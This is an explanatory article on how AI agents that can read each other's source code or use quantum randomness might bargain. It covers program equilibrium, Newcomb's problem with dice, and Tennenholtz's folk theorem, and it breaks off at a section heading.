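# Negotiation between AI agents that can read each other's source code or use quantum randomness

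## Visible code and unpredictable dice: what the rest needs

A software agent can bargain for a person or a company much as a human negotiator does, but with two differences. The other side may be able to read the program that decides what the agent will do. The agent may also use a physical source of randomness, such as measurements of single photons, whose results nobody can predict even after reading the whole program. Game theorists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have studied how each difference changes what two agents can agree on.

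In a simple example, agent A buys flour for a bakery and agent B buys it for a café. If the firms pool their orders, a bulk discount saves them $10, and the agents have to divide that surplus. Each agent names the share it wants. If the demands total $10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, there is no deal, and each firm orders on its own at the ordinary price. Agent A can read B's program, and B has a quantum dice device.

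Suppose A reads B's program and finds the rule "roll the dice; demand $5 half the time and $7 the other half". A now knows the odds but not the roll. Demanding $5 would earn A $5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2.50. Demanding $3 earns $3 for certain, so A demands $3. If B had instead used an ordinary random-number routine whose next output A could compute, A would have demanded $5 whenever B was about to demand $5, and $3 otherwise, for an average of $4. Predicting the roll would therefore earn A an extra dollar on average, while B averages $6 either way.

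### Games, bargains and threats

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of moves for each player, and for each player i a payoff function uᵢ that assigns a number to every combination of moves. A best response is a move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. Asking for $3, for example, was A's best response to B's program. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing only its own choice.

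The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional letters: T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a Prisoner's Dilemma as any game with T > R > P > S. Defecting is the best response whatever the other player does, since it scores 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

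A move from (1, 1) to (3, 3) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The flour deal also allows one. With A asking for $3, B could demand $7 every time instead of half the time, which would raise B's average from $6 to $7 without A losing anything.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if the talks fail. For the bakery and the café, it is $0 each. If the café had a standing offer from another supplier that saved it $2, its side of the disagreement point would be $2, and its agent would have no reason to accept less.

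A commitment fixes a player's later behaviour in a way that the other side can see and the player cannot undo. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must do so to avoid a crash. In the flour deal, B's program is a similar commitment, provided that the café cannot replace it after A has read it.

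A mixed strategy is a rule that assigns probabilities to moves instead of fixing one move, like B's half-and-half demand. It enters into one more definition. A player's minimax payoff is the most that the player can secure when the other side does its worst to that player. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, write it as

vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of E[uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

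where σᵢ is player i's mixed strategy, σ₋ᵢ is the other side's, and E stands for the average over the dice. The punishing side picks the mixed strategy that hurts most, and the victim then picks the best reply to it, knowing the probabilities but not the roll. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harshest thing to do to somebody is to defect, the best reply is to defect back, and the minimax payoff is 1. No threat can push a player who replies well below that level, so a player has no reason to accept an agreement that pays less.

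### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an observation that goes back to John von Neumann: a computer program is a set of instructions, and it is also a file that other programs can read. A program game puts this to use. The players do not choose moves directly. Each player i submits a program pᵢ, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the outputs are the moves. In the notation of Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, player i's payoff is

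uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) is the move that program 1 makes after reading program 2. Each program can normally read its own code as well.

The rules let a program use its input in any way, even an arbitrary one, such as cooperating if the fifth character of the opponent's program is an "a". A program may also ignore its input and always defect, so every move of the original game is still available. The program game adds conditional commitments. A player can submit "cooperate if the other program passes a certain test, otherwise defect", and the other side can check that it faces this program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one, which is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz's theorem concerns the payoffs that such pairs can reach.

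Human bargaining has no close counterpart to reading another agent's source code. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that one person may have a vague model of how another's brain works, but has no source code to run. But a charity that uses an AI system to allocate its donations could just publish the code.

Visible code, as the theory requires it, means that the other side can both read an agent's decision procedure and trust that this procedure is the one that will run. Without that trust, a published program is no more credible than an ordinary promise. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, even if it only means being able to read the code. Outsiders may be able to query a deployed model but not see its internals, or may know only which family of models it belongs to.

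There is also a technical nuisance. If each program runs the other to see what it will do, the two can go round for ever, and a program game needs a rule for programs that never halt. Authors have chosen differently:

- Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always finish, and gives anyone who submits a faulty program a payoff below everything in the game.
- Oesterheld lets endless running count as a default move, for instance defection.
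- Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, admits any program whatever. A program that never halts earns zero, an opponent that does halt earns the best payoff its own move could have brought, and each step of computation takes a tiny fraction off a player's payoff.
- Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined and compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1.

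The rule settles, among other things, whether a player can use an endless computation as a threat. (Oesterheld and Fortnow both set T at 4 in their own Prisoner's Dilemma, which shifts some numerical thresholds but not the order of the payoffs.)

### Dice that a reader can predict, and dice that nobody can

Barker and Kelsey (2015) describe two ways to generate random bits in the US government standard *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*. One is to measure an unpredictable physical process. The other is to compute the bits from a starting number, called the seed, using a fixed algorithm. The computed bits are pseudorandom, which means they look random but anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can predict them all. Barker and Kelsey promise unpredictability only if the seed stays secret, and an agent can't keep its seed secret if its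 whole program and state are open to inspection.

*Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy generator small enough to run by hand. It holds three bits. At each step it compares the first bit with the last, puts a 1 in front if they differ and a 0 if they match, and drops the last bit. From the seed 101 it goes through 010, 001, 100, 110, 111 and 011 and returns to 101.

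Suppose a program uses this generator to play rock-paper-scissors. It reads the three bits as a binary number, divides by three, and plays rock on remainder 0, paper on remainder 1 and scissors on remainder 2. The opponent has read the program and the seed.

| Round | Bits | Number | Remainder | Program plays | Opponent plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 2 | 2 | scissors | rock |
| 2 | 001 | 1 | 1 | paper | scissors |
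| 3 | 100 | 4 | 1 | paper | scissors |
| 4 | 110 | 6 | 0 | rock | paper |
| 5 | 111 | 7 | 1 | paper | scissors |
| 6 | 011 | 3 | 0 | rock | paper |
| 7 | 101 | 5 | 2 | scissors | rock |

The program's moves look haphazard, but it loses every round, for a constant payoff of −1 if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A better algorithm would not help while the seed is visible, because the opponent would run that algorithm too.

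A program playing rock-paper-scissors can use dice that its opponent cannot predict to play each move with probability 1/3. An opponent that reads all of the program's code learns only these probabilities, which don't help it, because any move it makes wins a third of the time, draws a third and loses a third, for an average payoff of 0. The program therefore also averages 0, its minimax payoff, however closely the opponent studies it. A player who wants to hold an opponent to 0 also needs unpredictable dice, because the opponent can beat any move it can compute.

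*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game to separate two kinds of prediction. In pure-strategy simulation, one agent predicts the other's exact move, including the result of the other's dice. In mixed-strategy simulation, it learns only the probabilities. In the flour deal, pure-strategy simulation was worth $4 to A and mixed-strategy simulation was worth $3.

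A program might also show its code and hide its seed. With the toy generator, an opponent can find the seed after three rounds at most by listing the sequences from all eight possible seeds and striking out those that do not fit the moves so far. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, apply this kind of elimination on behalf of an opponent with unlimited computing power, who can list every set of coin flips a player might have made. A realistic opponent cannot list all the values of a seed hundreds of bits long. As Hubáček and colleagues explain, if cryptographic pseudorandom generators exist (most cryptographers assume so, without proof), a player can stretch a few truly random bits into a long sequence that looks random to any opponent whose computing time is suitably bounded. A secret seed therefore protects an agent against some opponents,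 while protection against all of them comes from true randomness, meaning numbers that even someone who knows the agent's whole program and state cannot predict.

Physical noise is not necessarily unpredictable. On the classical account that Galvão and colleagues give, the voltage noise in a circuit is random only because nobody tracks every particle, so an adversary with finer methods might predict it better. In quantum theory, even a complete description of a system usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's results. But if a particle has a definite spin along some axis, measuring it along that axis gives a predictable result, so the designer of a quantum randomness device has to choose the measurement carefully. Companies already sell these devices.

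For bargaining, the quantum origin of the dice matters only because it guarantees that they are unpredictable. The forum post *Cheating Omega* considers using quantum dice against the near-infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, and asks how to negotiate with an agent that has them. Its author says the dice may not need to be quantum, as long as they are unpredictable.

### Private dice, shared dice and entangled particles

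So far only B has had dice, and only B has seen the roll. Cooper and colleagues define the alternatives precisely by treating dice as an extra input to a program. With private dice, each program receives its own independent random sequence. With shared randomness, both programs receive the same sequence, which neither controls.

The difference matters when two agents want chance to decide who gets the larger share. Suppose the bakery and the café agree that one of them will get $6 and the other $4. If each agent privately flips a coin to choose its demand, then a quarter of the time both ask for $6 and the deal collapses, and another quarter of the time both ask for $4 and leave $2 unclaimed. Each averages $3.50. With a single coin that both can see, the demands always add up to $10 and each averages $5. Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin, because an agent due $4 knows that the other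 is asking for $6 and that a higher demand would make the deal collapse. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which correlated signals guide the players and no player gains by departing from it alone.

Two agents can each hold one particle of an entangled pair and choose how to measure it. Each result by itself can be perfectly random, yet the two results are correlated. Bell's theorem, as Galvão and colleagues summarise it, shows that some of these correlations cannot be reproduced by any local hidden-variable model, so two agents who could not communicate and had only a list of coin flips drawn up beforehand could not imitate them.

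### Idealised agents and the kinds of evidence

The firmest results in this field concern idealised agents, which know the other side's code exactly and have computing power that is either unlimited or limited in a precisely stated way. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes both versions of one such agent, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The unlimited version searches through proofs of any length, so its search never ends if no proof exists. The limited version stops after checking proofs up to length k, so it is an ordinary program, though perhaps a very slow one.

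Real agents know less than ideal ones, and they are also slower. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, even with complete access to the network.

The evidence on how visible code and unpredictable dice affect a negotiation is therefore uneven. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment, which can expose a hidden assumption but measures nothing. Theorems establish what happens between agents that fit their definitions exactly. Informal models of bargaining are less certain but closer to cases like the $10 of flour money. Researchers have also run experiments with real agents, both short programs and language models, but usually without real stakes. Systems already in use have real stakes, but nobody designed them to test a theory of negotiation.

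## A thought experiment: quantum dice against a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known puzzle about dealing with someone who foresees your choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the puzzle, a being that almost always predicts people correctly, called Omega by later writers, sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both. Omega is in much the same position as an agent that has read the other side's program and moves first.

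In Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick set out two arguments. The first is that people who take only the closed box ("one-boxers") almost certainly get $1 million, while people who take both ("two-boxers") almost certainly get $1,000, so one should take only the closed box. The second is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone, so one should take both. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the state of the world, supports taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can bring about, supports taking both.

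Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and five recommended some form of cheating. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, however, more chose two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%), according to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*.

### Two quantum coins

The forum post *Cheating Omega*, by the user gilch (April 2017), describes a way to cheat the predictor. The chooser commits in advance to flip two quantum coins once the boxes are in place, and to take both boxes only if both coins land tails. Omega may know this plan but cannot know how the coins will land. Gilch reasons that Omega has to bet on one-boxing, which has a 75% chance, and so puts the million in the closed box. Three of the four possible results then pay $1,000,000 and the fourth pays $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,250.

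If the chooser takes both boxes with some other probability p below one half, the average is

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + p × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000 + 1,000p.

This approaches $1,000,500 as p approaches one half. No value of p is best, because the chooser can always go a little closer. Above one half, Omega expects two-boxing and leaves the closed box empty, so the average drops to $1,000p, which is just over $500 when p is just above one half. Raising p from 0.49 to 0.499 earns another $9 on average, but a chooser whose coins are slightly off could end up above one half and lose the million.

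Gilch also tries a fallible Omega, which predicts the more likely choice, then rolls a hundred-sided quantum die and reverses its prediction on one of the hundred numbers. Anyone who will probably one-box now finds the million 99% of the time and averages $990,000 + $1,000p, where p is the chance of two-boxing. Flipping two coins earns an average of $990,250, certain one-boxing $990,000 and certain two-boxing $11,000. If Omega reverses 49.9% of its predictions, the three averages are $501,250, $501,000 and $500,000. In both cases, the coins add $250 to the average from certain one-boxing because Omega's errors are independent of how the coins land.

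gilch then considers an Omega that merely flips a coin, and mistakenly puts the value of two-boxing at $500,500, which is $500 more than one-boxing. Dice can add the same $500 in the limit against a good predictor, and gilch concludes that with quantum dice Newcomb's problem is no longer "Newcomblike". But a two-boxer collects the open box's $1,000 every time, so two-boxing against the coin averages $501,000, or $1,000 more than one-boxing. Dice add only half as much because a player who uses them takes the open box only about half the time.

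So dice can add at most 0.05% to a one-boxer's million, but they reduce Omega's accuracy far more. Against an agent that decides by flipping two coins, an Omega that bets on the likelier act is right 75% of the time. The "99%" version is right in 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 74.5% of cases.

### A predictor that responds to the odds

All of these sums assume that Omega bets on the likelier act. It could follow another rule. Write f(p) for the chance that Omega fills the closed box when it faces somebody who will take both boxes with probability p. As long as the chooser's dice are independent of anything Omega did earlier, the average payoff is

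1,000,000 × f(p) + 1,000 × p.

The second term is at most $1,000, so the total depends almost entirely on f. Most replies to the dice trick amount to proposing a different f.

Nozick's original paper closed this loophole in an endnote, which says that the being leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that the chooser will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin or going by the colour of the next object they see. He repeated the rule in Gardner's column. Under this rule, a chooser who uses two coins earns $250 on average. Omega doesn't have to foresee how the coins land, only that the chooser means to use them, and anyone who can read the chooser's program can see that.

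In the comments under gilch's post, one reader suggested that Omega could fill the box only for people certain to one-box. Somebody objected that nobody is certain to do anything, since the chooser might die first, and the reader lowered the threshold to "greater than 99.95%". A chooser can still use dice under that rule, but p, the probability of two-boxing, has to stay below 0.0005, so the dice add less than 50 cents to the average payoff. Gilch's own Omega uses the same rule with a threshold of 50%.

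The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a reply that needs no bar. As Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, points out, Omega can roll dice too, and fill the closed box with exactly the probability that the chooser will one-box. Then f(p) = 1 − p, and the average is

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000p = 1,000,000 − 999,000p.

Using two coins now earns $750,250 on average. Each extra percentage point of two-boxing costs $9,990, so the best choice is p = 0, which is plain one-boxing.

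| How Omega fills the closed box | No dice (p = 0) | Two coins (p = 1/4) | p just under 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | about $1,000,500 |
| The same, reversed 1% of the time | $990,000 | $990,250 | about $990,500 |
| Never for a chooser who randomises | $1,000,000 | $250 | about $500 |
| With probability 1 − p | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | about $500,500 |

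Aaronson adds that the argument would hold even if the chooser's brain were a quantum system, since Omega needs only the probabilities. He concedes that Omega might be unable to learn the brain's quantum state, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. This problem doesn't arise when the chooser is a program, because Omega can copy its source code.

Omega could respond much less strongly and still make dice unprofitable. Suppose it lowers the chance of filling the box at a rate k, so that f(p) = 1 − kp. The average payoff is then 1,000,000 − (1,000,000k − 1,000)p, and dice lose money when k exceeds 0.001. The two-coin plan becomes unprofitable once Omega cuts the chance of a million from 100% to below 99.975%.

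Another commenter gave Omega more power still, and had it entangle the contents of the closed box with the coins, so that the million is there unless both land tails. This Omega in effect predicts every flip. The chooser's average is again $750,250, the same as against an Omega that knows only the odds and matches them. In Newcomb's problem, then, pure-strategy simulation gives Omega no more hold over the chooser than mixed-strategy simulation does. (Gilch complained that this version lets the contents depend on what happens after the boxes are in place, which is fair, but Aaronson's version has no such flaw.)

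Dice therefore help here against a predictor that guesses an act and responds to its guess, but not against one that responds suitably to the probabilities. The second kind of predictor is less accurate. If Omega predicts one-boxing with 75% probability, matching the two-coin plan, it is right in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, compared with 75% if it always predicts one-boxing. Gilch saw this problem and asked whether Omega should punish dice users by leaning towards two-box predictions, given that later choosers will judge it by its record.

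### Whether dice change the problem

Several commenters thought gilch had changed the subject. They argued that Omega predicts whatever the chooser does, so a predictor that can't predict dice isn't Omega. Gilch replied that quantum randomness devices exist, that no physically possible predictor can foresee their output, and that a decision theory meant for real agents has to cope with them.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, give an argument that settles most of this. Suppose Omega is right with the same probability α whichever act the chooser takes, and the act is independent of the prediction, as it must be if an unpredictable roll decides it after Omega has filled the boxes. Independence means that Omega predicts one-boxing equally often before a one-box choice and before a two-box choice. The first frequency is α and the second is 1 − α, so α must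 be one half. The only exception is a chooser who never takes one of the two acts, and so uses no dice. Gilch's perfect Omega fails the equal-accuracy condition, because it is right whenever the coins lead to one-boxing and wrong whenever they lead to two-boxing.

So the commenters were right that a chooser with working quantum dice cannot face the Omega of the original story. This matters less for negotiation than they thought, because nobody can simply stipulate that the other side foresees quantum measurements. Physical agents would encounter the version with dice.

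Wolpert and Benford use the same mathematics to argue more broadly that the whole paradox comes from mixing up two games. In the one-boxer's game, the chooser sets the probability of each act and Omega sets its own accuracy. In the two-boxer's game, Omega sets the probability of filling the box and the chooser acts independently of it. Each answer is right for its own game. This diagnosis is helpful, but it doesn't settle which game a person standing in front of the boxes is playing.

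Physicists have also proposed "quantum" versions of Newcomb's problem, but these have little to do with dice. Gardner's column included a letter from the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, who wondered whether the closed box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it. Nozick asked him to imagine that the box has a transparent back and that somebody has been looking into it for a week, which seems to make no difference to the choice. Piotrowski and Sładkowski, in *Quantum solution to the Newcomb's paradox*, represent the chooser's move as a quantum state and give Omega a device that transforms this state before and after the chooser acts. In between, the chooser may flip the state or leave it alone. Changing one's mind gains nothing because the device cancels the change, whereas the original Omega never touches the chooser's move. Chi and Jeong, in *Quantum Solution to the Extended Newcomb's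 Paradox*, replace the payoffs as well.

In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) challenges causal decision theory with a bet on entangled particles. The bet is favourable according to quantum mechanics, but someone who follows causal decision theory and holds certain beliefs about causes would refuse it. Cavalcanti says the bet is not directly analogous to Newcomb's problem.

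### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have mostly discussed randomising in connection with a different story. Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in that city. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* explains that if the traveller notices she is deciding to stay in Damascus, she concludes that she would be safe in Aleppo, and vice versa. If she follows a theory that requires acting on her latest beliefs, she can keep changing her mind forever.

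The blog post *Dicing with death* presents a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the traveller can pay a small fee to have her city chosen by a coin that Death cannot predict. The coin lowers her chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2. Yet under causal decision theory, she should seemingly keep her money. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to her and the coin costs 1. If she is undecided and thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, then on the causal calculation staying and fleeing are each worth 500, and the coin is worth 499. If she instead treats her choice as evidence of where Death is, each city is worth almost nothing and the coin is still worth 499. Ahmed takes this as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends the theory and suggests that its supporters can perhaps accept the verdict, because the intuition behind the example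 depends on a predictor with fantastic powers.

The coin also works against a Death who knows its odds, unlike dice in Newcomb's problem. Omega can respond to a randomiser by leaving the box empty, which hurts the randomiser whatever the dice show. Death has no such response because he can only be in one city, and a fair coin sends the traveller to the other one half the time. Unpredictable dice help a rock-paper-scissors player in the same way. So whether dice protect an agent from a predictor that knows its probabilities depends on how the predictor can respond.

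Whether randomizing helps also depends on whether the predictor can foresee the outcome. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) describes a game-show host who puts $100 in whichever of two closed boxes, A or B, he expects the contestant not to open. Opening A also earns a $10 bonus. A contestant who is sure to open A gets $10, and one who is sure to open B gets nothing. If the host knows only the odds, a contestant who flips a fair coin averages $55, which is half of the $100 plus half of the $10. If the host also foresees how the coin will land, she always opens the empty box and averages $5, less than the $10 she would get by always opening A.

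Plommer criticizes two proposals by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace, who hoped to rescue causal decision theory in cases like this by letting people decide on a probability instead of an act. He argues that the proposals sometimes value such a decision incorrectly, by averaging the values of the separate acts as if the dice had no connection with where the money is. With 45% confidence that the $100 is in A, each box looks worth $55, and so does any mixture of the two. But if the host foresees the result, a contestant with that confidence opens A 55% of the time, always finds the box she opens empty, and averages $5.50. Plommer compares this to betting on the species of one of two brothers, under a rule that one must bet on "dog" if the other brother is a cat and on "cat" if he is a dog. Each bet would be fair by itself, but the rule always loses because brothers are the same species.

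In the functional decision theory of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), an agent instead considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, given that the same function may be running in more than one place. This reasoning applies more naturally to a program whose opponent has a copy of it than to a traveller in Damascus.

### A predictor with nothing to lose

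Once Omega's rule for people who randomise is specified, the arithmetic is beyond dispute, but a thought experiment cannot show which rule a real counterpart would follow. Newcomb's problem is especially unhelpful there. The article *Newcomb's problem* notes that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes, so the problem isn't a game in game theory's sense. Omega can leave a box empty to punish a dice user and is no worse off for it.

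A bargainer usually has to give something up to follow the same policy. In the flour deal, B's program asked for $5 or $7 with equal odds, and A's best response was to ask for $3. Suppose A announces that it will ask for $5 against any program that might ask for more than $5. B's average then falls from $6 to $2.50, and B would do better to ask for $5 every time. But if B keeps randomizing anyway, A also averages $2.50, which is 50 cents less than it would get by asking for $3. The responder in the Ultimatum Game, who can accept a proposed split or leave both sides with nothing, has the same problem. The answer to Gilch's question about negotiating with an agent that has quantum dice therefore depends largely on whether the other side can commit to accepting that 50-cent loss, and on which side commits first.

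## Theorems about agents that compare code

In a program game, an agent can commit to a response that lowers its own payoff by submitting a program that carries it out. The oldest result about such games concerns a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

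In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and score 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched scores 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Defecting is still the best response to either move, but a player can't change its move without changing its program, and the other program reacts to that change. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so making code visible doesn't rule out mutual defection.

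CliqueBot avoids circularity by checking the other agent's code instead of its move. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The rule "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" also fails to determine an outcome, since two players who follow it could both cooperate or both defect. CliqueBot's rule, "I cooperate if and only if your program is the same as mine", always gives a definite answer.

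### Four versions of the idea

The economist Preston McAfee first described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. A program that doesn't receive its own code as input can't simply contain a full copy of itself for comparison, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. McAfee solved this self-reference problem with a formula from recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute.

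Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the result independently and learned of McAfee's paper just before going to print. Howard contributed a BASIC program that anyone could run. Its first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as stored data, and the last line marks the end. The program checks the first half of the opponent's code against the stored lines, then the second half against the same lines with the word DATA in front.

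Howard wanted to make sense of an old argument that a perfectly rational player should cooperate because an equally rational opponent will reach the same conclusion. Replacing "equally rational" with "running the same program" makes the argument precise. Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of the self-recognising program and five programs that always defect, where each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After every program has played the other nine once, each self-recogniser has 13 points and each defector has 9.

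Howard argued that two programs could cooperate by comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they differed in everything else. This was a reply to the objection that two identical programs are really one individual and so face no dilemma.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, extended the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other two-player games. Rubinstein calls a pair of moves enforceable if each player has a single punishing move that, whatever the other player does, leaves the other no better off than the agreed pair would. Every enforceable pair is the outcome of some equilibrium between programs. Tennenholtz then let programs output mixed strategies, allowed any number of players, and coined the term "program equilibrium".

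### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

For two players, the theorem says that a pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂) is the result of some program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that there are mixed strategies s₁ and s₂, with independent dice, such that v₁ = u₁(s₁, s₂) and v₂ = u₂(s₁, s₂).
- It gives each player at least that player's minimax payoff.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem after a similar result for repeated games, which circulated among them before anyone published it. Players in a repeated game punish a cheat in later rounds, but a program game has only one round, so the punishment comes in that round.

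To prove that every such pair is reachable, let both players submit this program:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, play s₁ when acting for player 1 and s₂ when acting for player 2.
2. Otherwise, play the mixed strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff.

The program needs its player's number as input, because two identical copies may have to play different strategies. If both players submit it, they get payoffs v₁ and v₂. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program punishes player 1, who then gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than v₁. The same holds for player 2, so neither player gains by submitting a different program.

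No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The programs play a pair of independently randomized mixed strategies, so the payoffs are feasible. Each player could also submit a program that ignores its input and plays the player's safest mixed strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that strategy averages at least the minimax payoff against any opponent, so a player who was getting less would switch to it.

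### Where the dice come in

Both lines of the program may require private randomness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agreed play could have A always cooperate and B cooperate with probability q. A then averages 3q, and B averages 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q. Since A's minimax payoff is 1, the theorem allows any q of at least 1/3. At q = 1/3, A averages 1, the same as under mutual defection, while B averages about 4.33.

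This agreement fails if B's dice are pseudorandom and the seed is in the agreed program. A could then work out, before submitting a program, whether B would defect. If so, A would submit a program that defects and get 1 instead of 0.

Punishment can need dice too, as in a game that Kalai and colleagues use. A trend setter and a copier each choose style A, style B or giving up. The copier wants to match the trend setter's style, the trend setter wants to differ, and each does best if the other gives up. Each cell gives the trend setter's payoff, then the copier's:

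| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: gives up** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the trend setter breaks an agreement, the copier's program can punish it by choosing between the two styles at random with equal odds, which limits the trend setter's average payoff to 2. If the trend setter could compute that random choice in advance, it would always pick the style the copier didn't choose and get 3, so it would break any agreement that gave it less than 3.

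Rubinstein's result, which relies on fixed punishing moves, covers no outcome of this game. A fixed punishing move leaves the other player 3, and no single cell pays both players at least 3. Tennenholtz's theorem does better. Suppose each player gives up with probability q and otherwise picks a style at random. Each then averages

2(1 − q)² + 10q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 3/8, where it equals 3⅛. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this is the best equal payoff that Tennenholtz's programs can reach.

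The two players would do much better to toss one coin to decide who gives up, which would average 5 each. As in the flour deal, independent dice can't reproduce a shared coin toss. With independent dice, the payoffs (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each feasible, but (5, 5), the point halfway between them, isn't. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish payoffs feasible without correlation, which are the ones in Tennenholtz's theorem, from payoffs feasible with correlation. Kalai and colleagues reach (5, 5) by having each player attach a random number to its commitment and combining the two numbers into a single roll that neither player controls.

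### One extra space

CliqueBot is extremely brittle. Howard pointed out that anyone can copy the BASIC program, add some spaces to one line and change the stored data to match. The variant recognises its own copies but not the original. If five copies of it replace the five defectors in Howard's tournament, all ten programs are designed to cooperate with their own copies, but each scores only 13 points, compared with 18 if all ten were identical.

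According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee's and Howard's programs would have defected against each other, although both follow the same rule. Oesterheld gave Filan a simpler example of this, in which one programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch only returns the players to mutual defection. In other games, it can leave both sides worse off than if neither had used conditional programs. In the flour deal, the harshest punishment is to demand the whole $10. Suppose the bakery's and the café's programs are both meant to split the money evenly, but one contains an extra comment. Because the programs don't match, each demands $10 and both firms get nothing. Two simple programs that always demand $5 would have made the deal.

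A programmer could add a list of acceptable programs. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the list should include only programs that would cooperate in return, so the two programmers still have to anticipate each other. Howard's subroutine comparison helps when two programs differ in unrelated parts, but two teams that write the subroutine separately face the same problem again. The simplest remedy, which Oesterheld also mentions, is for the two sides to talk first and agree on the exact text. That seems practical for a single deal but is much harder for large programs that different people write at different times. This is why later researchers turned to programs that prove things about each other or simulate each other.

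Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody has formalized "robust" as a solution concept. Part of the difficulty is deciding which differences between programs are harmless. An extra space is clearly harmless, but it's less clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Which split?

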